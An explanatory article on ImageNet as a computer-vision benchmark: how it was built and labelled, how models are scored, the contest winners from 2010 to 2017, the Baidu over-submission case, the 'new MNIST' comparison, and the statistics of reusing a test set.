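# ImageNet as a Benchmark for Computer Vision, and Whether It Has Become the New MNIST

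## What ImageNet is and how models are scored on it

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with the name of something in it. A group at Princeton University introduced it in 2009, and by 2014 the full collection held more than 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. When researchers say "ImageNet", though, they usually mean a subset with 1,000 categories, also called ImageNet-1k. This subset took its present form in 2012 for a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), and became the standard test for programs that recognise objects. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on it is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

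Since about 2017, people have also compared ImageNet with MNIST, usually as a criticism. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s that almost any modern method classifies almost perfectly. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how ImageNet was built, what its scores measure, and what people object to in MNIST.

### Classification and unseen images

An image classification model takes in the pixels of a picture and gives a score to every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. The model learns from a training set of labelled pictures. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. This agreement is weak evidence that the model can classify new pictures, because a program that stored every training picture with its label would score 100% on those pictures but could not classify new ones.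 So researchers score the model on a test set of labelled pictures kept out of training.

What they would really like to know is how often the model errs on any picture of the relevant kind, including all the ones nobody has taken yet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write this as the probability that the model's answer differs from the label when picture and label come at random from an underlying distribution. Nobody can compute that probability, because nobody has the distribution. The error on the test set stands in for it:

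test error = (test images on which answer and label differ) / (all test images)

The substitution works if the test images resemble the pictures that matter and nobody chose or tuned the model using its score on the test images. Much of the argument about ImageNet is over whether these conditions hold.

### How the pictures got their labels

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups by kind, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog", and so on up to "mammal". WordNet has around 80,000 groups of nouns, and the researchers planned to find 500 to 1,000 clean pictures each for most of them.

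To find candidates, the team searched for each category's name and synonyms on several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added variations, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This brought in over 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

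Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cleaned the candidate pictures. Each worker saw the definition of one category and a batch of pictures, and marked every picture that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several people voted on each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. For each category, the team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures, and used those votes to estimate how reliable fewer votes would be. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the confidence passed a set threshold.

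*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the contest's organisers picked 1,000 categories from the full collection so that none was a subtype of another. In 2012 they replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which is why 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

Volkov and colleagues re-examined an ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" and found eight of the 1,000 classes in it: the mouse, a computer keyboard, the keyboard's space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade. The photograph almost certainly got its label because somebody searched for "computer mouse". The query supplied the proposed label, and the workers kept it after answering only whether the photograph contained a computer mouse. If the same photograph had turned up in a search for "desk",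 the workers could have said yes to that too, and a model that answered "computer mouse" would now be marked wrong. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose between classes and did not even know what the other classes were. Researchers measured the consequences in detail only in 2020 and 2021.

The makers checked their labels. An independent group judged 99.7% of a sample from the full collection to be correctly labeled. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images themselves and found five errors, which also works out to 99.7% correct. But if the checkers only looked for the named object, they would count the mouse photograph as correct.

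WordNet's nouns include many words for people, some of them slurs. In 2019 the ImageNet team set out to remove 1,593 of the full collection's 2,832 person categories as unsafe. In 2021 the team released a version of the 1,000-class set with people's faces blurred, and models scored nearly as well on it as on the original.

### Three sets, and the one that everybody uses

The contest page that ImageNet (2015) published gives the sizes, which had not changed since 2012:

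| Set | Images | Images per class | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | hidden |

The organisers took the training images directly from the full ImageNet collection. They gathered new images in the same way for the validation and test sets and divided them randomly between the two.

Researchers usually try out ideas on a validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. The contest enforced this by having entrants send their answers for the 100,000 test images to a server and withholding the results until the competition closed. Outside the contest, the 50,000 validation images were far more convenient, since their labels have been available for years and anyone could score a model on them as often as they liked. Recht and colleagues note that most papers both developed and tested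 their models on the validation set. An "ImageNet score" in a paper is therefore nearly always a validation score.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy counts only a model's first guess, while top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the recorded label is among the model's five best guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues use the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains a strawberry and an apple. A model that ranks "apple" first and "strawberry" second is wrong under top-1 accuracy but right under top-5.

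The organisers adopted the top-5 rule because labelling every object in more than a million images was impractical, and it seemed unfair to penalise a model for correctly naming an object that they had not labelled. They also tried a third measure, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the contest used top-5 alone.

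Top-5 scoring is lenient. Tsipras and colleagues observe that when a picture contains only one object, a model can make up to four clear mistakes and still be scored as correct. Top-5 accuracy can be much higher than top-1 accuracy. For example, the best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 96% on top-5 and 83% on top-1. As models improved, top-5 scores approached 100%, and top-1 is now the usual figure.

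### How small a difference counts

A score on 50,000 pictures is an estimate, like an opinion poll. Draw another 50,000 from the same source and the same model will do slightly better or worse by luck. The standard formula for the 95% margin, for a model with accuracy p on n images, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000), or about 0.00134. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for a reported 90.0% runs from about 89.7% to 90.3%.

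Margins of error of this size were not a problem in the contest's early years. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated their margins at 99.9% confidence by randomly resampling the test images many times and rescoring each entry. The 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.66%, with a range of 6.40% to 6.92%. The runner-up's range began at 7.05%. Third and fourth place, at 8.06% and 8.11%, were statistically tied.

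Comparing two separate margins wastes information, however. Both models see the same photographs, so if the sample happens to be a hard one, both suffer. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. Let a be the number of images that only model A gets wrong, and b the number that only model B gets wrong. By the test that Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, set out, A is worse than B with 95% confidence if

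a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b)

In their example, model A makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and model B makes 170. The margins of error around their error rates, 2.0% and 1.7%, overlap. B is still clearly better if 40 of the images are misclassified only by A and 10 only by B, because the difference is 30 and a difference of 12 would have been enough to show that B is better.

The same arithmetic applies to ImageNet. If two models score near 90% and exactly one of them is right on 1,000 of the 50,000 images, a gap of 54 images, or 0.11 points, is enough to separate them. Their margins of error would stop overlapping only at a gap of more than half a point. The more similar the two models' mistakes are, the smaller the gap the test can detect. The test requires each model's answers image by image, so a reader cannot run it from two published percentages. It accounts for chance in the draw of images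 but does not correct for wrong labels.

### MNIST and its career

MNIST is much smaller than ImageNet. *THE MNIST DATABASE* describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a single handwritten digit from 0 to 9. US Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges put the set together in 1994 and released it in 1998, and for over a decade it was the standard dataset for comparing learning algorithms.

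MNIST was hard at first. On LeCun and colleagues' list of results, a simple linear classifier from 1998 gets 12.0% of the test digits wrong. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (a model that slides small pattern detectors across the image), reduced the error to 0.95%, and to 0.8% with artificially distorted digits added to its training data. By 2003 the lowest error was 0.4%. In 2012 a committee of 35 networks reached 0.23%, or 23 wrong digits out of 10,000. The previous record was 0.27%, a difference of four digits, which is within the sampling margin of about nine at this level.

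Researchers kept using MNIST anyway. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), which introduced a replacement made of clothing pictures in the same format, attributed MNIST's popularity to its small size, which let people check ideas quickly, and to its inclusion in every software library. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls MNIST more of a sanity check than a benchmark, and another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), says the best models miss only a few pathological digits.

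### Four meanings of "MNIST-like"

Someone who calls ImageNet the new MNIST may mean any of four things, and they do not imply one another.

Calling ImageNet the new MNIST may mean that models can now be trained on it quickly. Ying (2017) used the phrase in this sense in *ImageNet is the new MNIST*, the talk that gave the comparison its slogan. Google's new chips could train a standard model on ImageNet in under an hour. In this sense the comparison is praise, since a quick test is useful as long as researchers can still use it to tell good ideas from bad.

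More often people mean that scores have come too near the ceiling, the highest score a model could earn by recognising objects correctly, given the errors in the labels. *Training on test data* (2019) complains that ordinary methods easily reach 97% on MNIST, so researchers learn less from comparing them. A benchmark is saturated when its best models score so close together near the ceiling that nobody can reliably rank them. Whether ImageNet is saturated depends on where its ceiling is, and with labels like the mouse photograph's, that could be well below 100%.

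A third criticism is adaptive overfitting. If thousands of researchers keep whatever scores well on the same images, their models may end up suited to those images, and the scores will exceed the models' true accuracy. This effect turned out to be mild on MNIST, even though hundreds of papers had used its 10,000 test digits. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had set aside and never distributed, and scored old and new methods on them. LeNet-5's error rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and other models also did slightly worse, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. So MNIST stopped being a useful benchmark mainly because it was easy, and much less because of overuse.

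The last meaning is that better scores on the benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. *Effects of Dataset properties on the training of GANs* (2018) reports some researchers' view that a model can do well on MNIST and still fail in real applications. *Dive into Deep Learning* adds that MNIST drew effort towards families of algorithms that work well on unusually clean data. A benchmark can have this fault even when scores are well below the maximum and models haven't overfitted to it. For ImageNet, it would mean that a model can gain two points without getting better at reading X-rays, or even at naming the same objects in photographs from another source.

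## From contest to standard test, 2009 to 2017

### Vision benchmarks before ImageNet

The practice of scoring rival methods on one shared test came to machine learning from speech recognition. Ludwig Schmidt, one of Recht's co-authors, tells the story in a lecture. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that speech researchers built elaborate systems, spent a lot of money and learned nothing certain from them. Funding for the field then dried up for ten to twenty years. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, restarted it in 1986 on the condition that a neutral agency would score every system on the same data with the same measure.

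The main test of this kind in computer vision was PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that ran from 2005 to 2012. Entrants received labelled training pictures of everyday objects, such as aeroplanes and cars, and had to recognise the same kinds of object in new pictures. In the first year the organisers also gave out the test labels. Some entrants ran many settings of their programs on the test set and reported only the best result, so in later years the organisers withheld the labels until the contest was over.

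PASCAL VOC had 20 classes, and its 2010 edition had 19,737 pictures. Caltech 101, from 2004, had more classes but only about 9,000 pictures, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 per class. LabelMe had 37,000 pictures, but its annotators chose their own names for objects, so there was no fixed list of classes to test against. TinyImages had 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels, so Russakovsky and colleagues considered it less suitable for testing.

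ImageNet began as a bet that computer vision needed data more than cleverer models. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall three attempts to build it. The first plan was to have undergraduates check the pictures. Checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories, with three people looking at every picture at a speed of two pictures a second, would have taken 600 million seconds, or about 19 years of uninterrupted work. The team then considered letting algorithms do part of the sorting, but decided against it because a dataset built by machine could only match the best algorithms of the time, and they wanted one that would improve on them. The third attempt, which used Mechanical Turk, succeeded with the help of about 49,000 people in 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

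### The first two contests

To compare methods, researchers needed a shared test as well as the collection of pictures described in the 2009 paper. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, credits the contest with making ImageNet influential, because every group trained on the same pictures and was scored on the same hidden test. The first contest, in 2010, had 1,000 classes and 1.46 million images, far more than PASCAL VOC.

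Eleven teams entered. The best, from the electronics company NEC and two American universities, had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the worst had 78.7%. (A program that names five classes at random gets 99.5% wrong, a score that one team did manage in 2014.)

NEC's method was typical of the period. It first described each small patch of the picture with hand-designed formulas that recorded such things as the directions of edges. It then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Only the last step used the labels, to train a fairly simple classifier to match lists to classes. If the formulas missed something important, the classifier could not recover it.

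Only four teams took part in classification in 2011, and there was little sign that most of the field was interested. Xerox's European research centre won with a refined version of the same approach and an error of 25.8%, 2.4 points lower than the year before. At that pace, the error would have taken another decade to get near zero.

### AlexNet

Six teams entered in 2012. Five used older methods and had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0%, 27.1%, 29.6% and 34.5%. The sixth, from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 16.4%. Chance in the selection of test images could not explain the gap, because the Toronto team's 99.9% confidence interval ended at 16.8% and the runner-up's began at 25.7%.

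The team was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, and their model became known as AlexNet. It was a convolutional network, like LeNet-5, which had read MNIST's digits in 1998. Their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes how it works. The first layer slides 96 small pattern detectors across the picture. Four more layers of this type look for patterns in the previous layer's output. Two further layers combine the results, and a last one turns them into a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The detectors start as random noise and are all learned from the labelled pictures, so none of them is designed by hand.

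The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, roughly 50 for every training picture, which was ample room to memorise the training set. The team reported that it overfitted a lot. To reduce this, they trained it on random 224-by-224 cut-outs of each 256-by-256 picture and on their mirror images, which gave over two thousand slightly different versions of every picture. They also used dropout, which switched off each unit in the two combining layers with a probability of one half every time a picture came through during training, so the network couldn't rely on any particular unit.

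Training speed was the other difficulty. Older networks passed each unit's input through an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, which slows learning. AlexNet instead used max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it trained much faster. The team also wrote custom code for graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that can do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training took about a week on two GPUs.

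None of these parts was decisive on its own. Schmidt puts the contribution of each at between zero and two percentage points, and says that Krizhevsky tuned the model on ImageNet for a year. Schmidt considers it hard to settle whether other methods would have come as far with that much work, but there is some evidence that not all of them would have. Other researchers spent years on image features based on wavelets, a tool from signal processing. By 2020 these had beaten AlexNet by six points, while convolutional networks had gained 32.

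The result was controversial at first, but it was difficult to explain away, largely because of how the organisers had set up the contest. The test labels were secret, so the team could not have fitted its model to them. All six teams could use the same training pictures, so the advantage had to come from the method. With extra pictures from the full collection, AlexNet's error was lower still, at 15.3%. AlexNet also beat the older methods on the 2010 test, whose labels the organisers had since released. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported an error of 18.9% on that test, against NEC's 28.2%. The same network won the 2012 contest's other main task, which also requires a program to draw a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% to the runner-up's 50.0%.

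Twenty-four teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Li and Deng had hoped their project would produce a benchmark and better object recognition, and they later listed the revival of neural networks among its unexpected outcomes. By 2017 the AlexNet paper had 13,259 citations, three times as many as the paper that introduced ImageNet.

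### The winners from 2010 to 2017

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of entries for each year. A team could submit several entries, and both counts below cover all of the contest's tasks.

| Year | Winner in classification | Main method | Top-5 error | Entries | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | hand-designed features | 28.2% | 35 | 11 |
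| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features | 25.8% | 15 | 4 |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | convolutional network, 8 layers | 16.4% | 29 | 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% | 81 | 24 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | convolutional network, 22 layers | 6.7% | 123 | 36 |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | residual network, 152 layers | 3.57% | 157 | 68 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | deep convolutional networks | 2.99% | 172 | 84 |
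| 2017 | SENet (Momenta and Oxford) | networks that reweight their own features | 2.25% | 115 | 28 |

The first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest, because the organisers replaced 321 of the classes in 2011 and added the dog breeds in 2012. From 2012 on, the classes and the test images stayed the same. Most of the team counts come from Schmidt. He counts 32 teams for 2014, while the organisers' paper reports 36.

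Clarifai, a company founded by Matthew Zeiler, won in 2013 largely by refining AlexNet. It visualized a network's detectors to choose better layer designs, and averaged the answers of several networks.

The next large drop in error came in 2014, from networks with more layers. The runner-up that year, VGG from the University of Oxford, had an error of 7.3% with a plain design of up to 19 layers. Nearly all its detectors were three pixels wide and three high. Two of these in a row cover the same area as one five-by-five detector but have fewer numbers to learn, so the team could use more layers. GoogLeNet ran detectors of several sizes side by side at each stage and joined their outputs. To limit the computation in its 22 layers, it condensed the data with small detectors before passing it to the larger ones.

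Simply adding more layers then stopped improving results. In *Deep Residual Learning*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one did worse. It also did worse on the images it had trained on, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have done at least as well by copying the 18 layers and having the additional ones pass their input along unchanged, but the training algorithm failed to find that solution.

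The remedy was to make it easy to find. In an ordinary network, a pair of layers takes an input x and has to learn the whole desired output H(x). In a residual network the input also skips around the layers, and the network adds it back afterwards:

H(x) = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to learn F(x), the change to be made. If no change is useful, the training algorithm can push their numbers towards zero, and x passes through unchanged. With this design, deeper networks were again more accurate. On the validation set, residual networks with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers had top-5 errors of 7.4%, 6.7%, 6.1% and 5.7%. The contest entry averaged several networks and reached 3.57%, which led to claims that machines now beat people at the task. The 152-layer network also needed less computation than VGG.

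### Why the field settled on ImageNet

ImageNet's most obvious attraction was its size. A network like AlexNet needed over a million pictures to train at all, and no other collection with checked labels had that many. The 1,000 classes also made the test hard enough to stay useful. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues found the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each class. It was 100% on 121 classes and 59% on the hardest. The difficult classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant". The organisers concluded that the dataset was "far from saturated".

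The fixed training set may have mattered as much. If every lab gathers its own pictures, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better method or from better data. Russakovsky and colleagues showed how much data can matter in the contest's detection task, where a program has to find every object in the picture. The organisers enlarged the training set for that task in 2014. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 system scored 22.6 on the task's 100-point scale. The same system scored 26.3 after training on the larger set, and the team's new 2014 system scored 32.0 on that set. So almost four points of the improvement came from data and almost six from the method. The classification training set stayed the same from 2012, so later researchers did not have to separate the two effects. From 2014 teams could also use outside pictures, but the contest ranked those entries separately.

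Because the validation labels were public, researchers could test their models at any time, without waiting for the next contest or submitting results to a server for a score. Nobody counted how often they did this.

ImageNet spread beyond image classification because researchers reused models trained on it. The early layers of these networks respond to edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for nearly any task with pictures. In this approach, called pretraining, a researcher with a few thousand images of something else can take such a network, replace the last layer and continue training. Kaiming He and colleagues, whose team also won the contest's detection task in 2015, illustrate the effect with detection on PASCAL VOC. The best hand-designed system had scored 34 out of 100. A system built on AlexNet scored 58, one built on VGG 66, and one built on ResNet 86, though the last also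 had more data and other improvements. Better ImageNet models therefore seemed useful even to people with no interest in the contest's 1,000 classes, and researchers began to study how reliably such gains carry over to other tasks.

By 2017 researchers were naming datasets after ImageNet, including SpaceNet for satellite images, ShapeNet for three-dimensional shapes and MusicNet for music. ImageNet's makers had thought its WordNet hierarchy and the size of its full collection were its most distinctive features, but Li and Deng noted that relatively few works used the hierarchy and that most researchers still pretrained on only the contest's million images.

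### The Baidu case

By 2015, ImageNet records made the news, and large companies competed to set them. That spring, The Register (2015) reported that Microsoft had reached an error rate of 4.94% and Google 4.8%, and that the Chinese search company Baidu claimed 4.58%.

These were scores on the hidden test set. Between contests, researchers could submit answers to the organisers' server at most twice a week. ImageNet (2015) reported on 2 June that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

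The organisers gave two reasons why this mattered. A team that can test many slight variations of a model can pick whichever happens to score best, an advantage the organisers called small but potentially significant. The team can also use test results to choose which ideas to pursue, when it should use only the training and validation sets for that.

A rough calculation supports that description. At an error rate of 4.6% on 100,000 images, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good models whose mistakes were unrelated, the lowest measured error would be about 0.18 points below the models' true error by chance. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Variations of one model make mostly the same mistakes, so the actual gain from chance was probably well below 0.18 points. Chance could still have produced part of the lead, but outsiders could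 not tell how much.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake and added a note to the paper. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu later dismissed a team leader after finding that this person had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

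The case is still the best-known scandal in the contest's history. Baidu broke a rule that protected the 100,000 hidden images, but no rule stopped a lab from making 200 attempts on the 50,000 validation images in an afternoon and publishing the best result.

### Why the contest ended

The last contest was held in 2017. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), the announcement of the closing workshop, said the workshop would focus on unanswered questions and future directions. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the usual explanation of why the contest ended, that the classification task had essentially served its purpose because the winning error was under 2.5%.

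That is fair, but the 2017 contest still had a clear winner. The official results on the ImageNet site list an error of 2.251% for SENet and 2.481% for the next team. The gap is 230 of the 100,000 test images, and the margin of error of each score is only about 0.1 percentage points. The winning error was also a quarter lower than in 2016, a bigger relative improvement than from 2015 to 2016. The order was close to meaningless only among the winning team's own five entries, which were within 19 images of one another.

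In absolute terms, however, little improvement was still possible. The error had fallen by almost ten percentage points in 2012 and by less than one in 2017. The number of teams had also dropped, from 84 in 2016 to 28 in 2017. And the organisers no longer thought naming objects was the interesting problem. In their closing talk, Li and Deng discussed a photograph of several people in a room, one of them standing on a scale. A program could correctly label the people and the scale without recognising that another man has his foot on the scale as a prank and that the onlookers are laughing about it. Li and Deng wanted tests of whether programs could understand a scene in this way.

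On 26 July 2017, the day of the workshop, ImageNet (2017) announced that Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, would host the challenges from then on. Most researchers continued to report validation scores, but there was no longer a yearly contest on hidden images alongside them.

### "ImageNet is the new MNIST"

Chris Ying of Google gave the talk with this title on 9 December 2017, less than five months after the last contest. He spoke about training speed at a workshop of the machine learning conference NIPS. The workshop's page, NIPS's *Deep Learning At Supercomputer Scale* (2017), is about how researchers could "turn months into minutes". According to the page, training a leading model on ImageNet had taken more than a month five years earlier, though the AlexNet team's own figure was about a week. Facebook had recently cut the time to an hour.

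Ying presented a series of runs on Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. Each run trained a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, by going through the training set 90 times:

| TPU devices | Images per step | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 23 h 22 min | 76.6% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 5 h 48 min | 76.3% |
| 16 | 4,096 | 1 h 30 min | 76.5% |
| 32 | 8,192 | 45 min | 76.1% |
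| 64 | 16,384 | 22 min | 75.0% |

The second column explains both the speed and the loss of accuracy. In each training step, the network processes a batch of images, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers once. Ying had to use a large batch to keep 64 devices busy, because the devices divide each batch among themselves. The run on one device made about 450,000 adjustments, while the run on 64 made about 7,000 larger ones. Larger batches work almost as well up to a point, but beyond it the network learns less. When Ying raised the batch to 65,536 images, accuracy fell to 65.4%. A run that started with 8,192 images per step and switched to 16,384 partway through kept accuracy at 76.1% and took just under half an hour.

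Ying found ImageNet MNIST-like in its pace of work. A lab with enough hardware could now try an idea on ImageNet and see the result within the hour. It could also let a program test thousands of network designs automatically. The slogan can't have meant that ImageNet was solved, because even the best run in the table got nearly one picture in four wrong by top-1 accuracy. Ying went on to ask what the "new ImageNet" should be, and the slide listed bigger datasets as candidates, including the full ImageNet collection.

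Training times kept falling. In *Image Classification at Supercomputer Scale*, Ying, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 in 2.2 minutes on 1,024 newer TPU chips, processing over a million images a second. Accuracy was 76.3%, the same as in their 7.2-hour run on four older chips. An improved training algorithm let them use batches of 32,768 images without the earlier loss of accuracy. They also had to read the image files faster, because the chips now processed images faster than ordinary software could supply them.

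The 2.2-minute run on 1,024 chips used about 38 hours of chip time, more than the 29 hours used by the 7.2-hour run on older, slower chips. Ying and colleagues achieved this speed with hardware that few universities could get.

But the price of an ordinary run was falling too. Stanford DAWN, a research project, kept a public list of what it cost to train a model to 93% top-5 accuracy on rented machines. Of its own entries from October 2017, one cost $1,113 and took ten days, and the other cost $2,323 and took thirteen. In April 2018 a team from the teaching organisation fast.ai and its students reached the same accuracy for $72 in three hours, and Google reached it for $49 in seven and a half hours. Part of the saving came from the choice of network, since the October entries used a 152-layer residual network and the fast.ai team used a 50-layer one.

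By late 2026 the cost is probably lower still. Ying and colleagues count about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for one pass through the training set, or 2.9 × 10¹⁸ for 90 passes. If a current data-centre GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and a tenth of that in practice, the run would take about eight hours. At a rent of two to three dollars an hour, it would cost around $16 to $24. This is an estimate, but a student could still afford the experiment if the true cost were a few times higher.

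In Ying's sense, the comparison with MNIST was already reasonable in 2017 for a lab with Google's hardware, and has since become reasonable for almost everyone. It applies to ResNet-50 but not to the networks that set records. Schmidt recalls that networks grew after AlexNet until training the largest took weeks on dozens of GPUs and cost about $30,000 a run.

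## The theory of reusing a test set

As training gets cheaper, researchers score more models on the same validation images. Many also use those scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes this as common practice and notes that the code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three well-known image models, labels the validation set "test".

Reusing a test set risks adaptive overfitting, which can happen even if no model trains on the test images. Researchers only need to see test scores and let them guide what they try next. Theorists have calculated that the effect can be very large in the worst case. It is harder to explain why ordinary research might stay far from that worst case, though there are several partial answers.

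### Models chosen in advance

Suppose researchers choose k models before anyone sees a test score. Luck in the draw of the n test images will push some scores above the models' true accuracy and others below it, and the more models there are, the luckier the luckiest will be. Two standard results limit how far this can go. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total chance to δ and solving for ε gives

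ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of the models' true accuracies. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Models | Largest error of any score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 points |

The error grows so slowly because k enters only through its logarithm. The formula is also pessimistic because it has to hold for models of any accuracy, and chance affects scores most when a model is right half the time. Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) calculated the exact probabilities for models with 75.6% accuracy, the average of 66 ImageNet models. They found that 257,397 such models could all score within one point of their true accuracy with 95% confidence, while the formula allows only about 550.

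If this were the whole story, nobody would need to worry about ImageNet wearing out.

### When the next model depends on the last score

The calculation assumes that the test images had no influence on which models people tried. Ordinary research breaks this assumption almost immediately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that when a researcher designs a second model after seeing the first one's score, information from the test set has influenced the design, so the test images are no longer a fresh random sample for the second model.

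The union bound still works if it covers every model the researcher might have submitted under any sequence of scores. A score on n images can take n + 1 values, so a researcher who responds to scores by a fixed rule could submit any of (n + 1)^(k−1) models in round k. The rule determines all of these models before the first score is known, so the formula applies with their number in place of k. But the logarithm of that number is about k·ln(n), so the error now grows roughly like √(k·ln(n) / (2n)).

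With 50,000 images, the formula guarantees that scores after 100 rounds are within about ten points of the true accuracy. After 10,000 rounds, it gives a margin of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces errors almost as large as this guarantee allows, so the weak guarantee reflects a real danger and not just a crude proof. The attack takes place in a contest with two classes, where entrants submit a list of labels for the test items and receive a score.

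The attacker submits k lists of labels generated by coin tosses and discards every list that scores below 50%. The attacker then takes the majority label for each test item across the remaining lists and submits these labels as a final list.

On a test set of 4,000 items with two possible labels, a list of random guesses gets 2,000 right on average, give or take 32. The lists that score above half get about 2,025 right on average, or 50.6%. Each of these lists therefore carries a little information about every label, and a majority vote among them combines it. With 100 random lists, about 50 score above half, and their majority vote gets 53.6% of the items right. With 400 lists it gets 57%, and with 1,600 it gets 64%. Quadrupling the number of lists roughly doubles the gain over 50%, which is about 0.23 × √(k/n) for k lists and n items, as long as k is well below n. The majority vote's true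 accuracy is still 50%, because it would be guessing on new items.

The attacker chose the first 400 lists in advance, so the formula for models chosen that way applies to them, and their scores should all be within 3.5 points of 50%. The 401st list depends on those scores and is off by seven points, so one such submission is enough to break the guarantee.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public scores. The final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounded its public scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to hinder the attack. Rounding interferes only when it is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

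*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how a careful analyst can unintentionally do much the same thing as someone who submits coin tosses. Its imaginary analyst has 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records (a "holdout set"). Each record has 10,000 measurements and a label, all of them random noise. The analyst looks for measurements that correlate with the label in the training records, keeps only those that also do so in the holdout set, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. Each measurement is in effect a list of random guesses, so the holdout check selects those that match the holdout labels by luck, even though it looks like a prudent step. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can beat 50% on new records.

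### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program, Thresholdout, that sits between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, for example, the program computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering.

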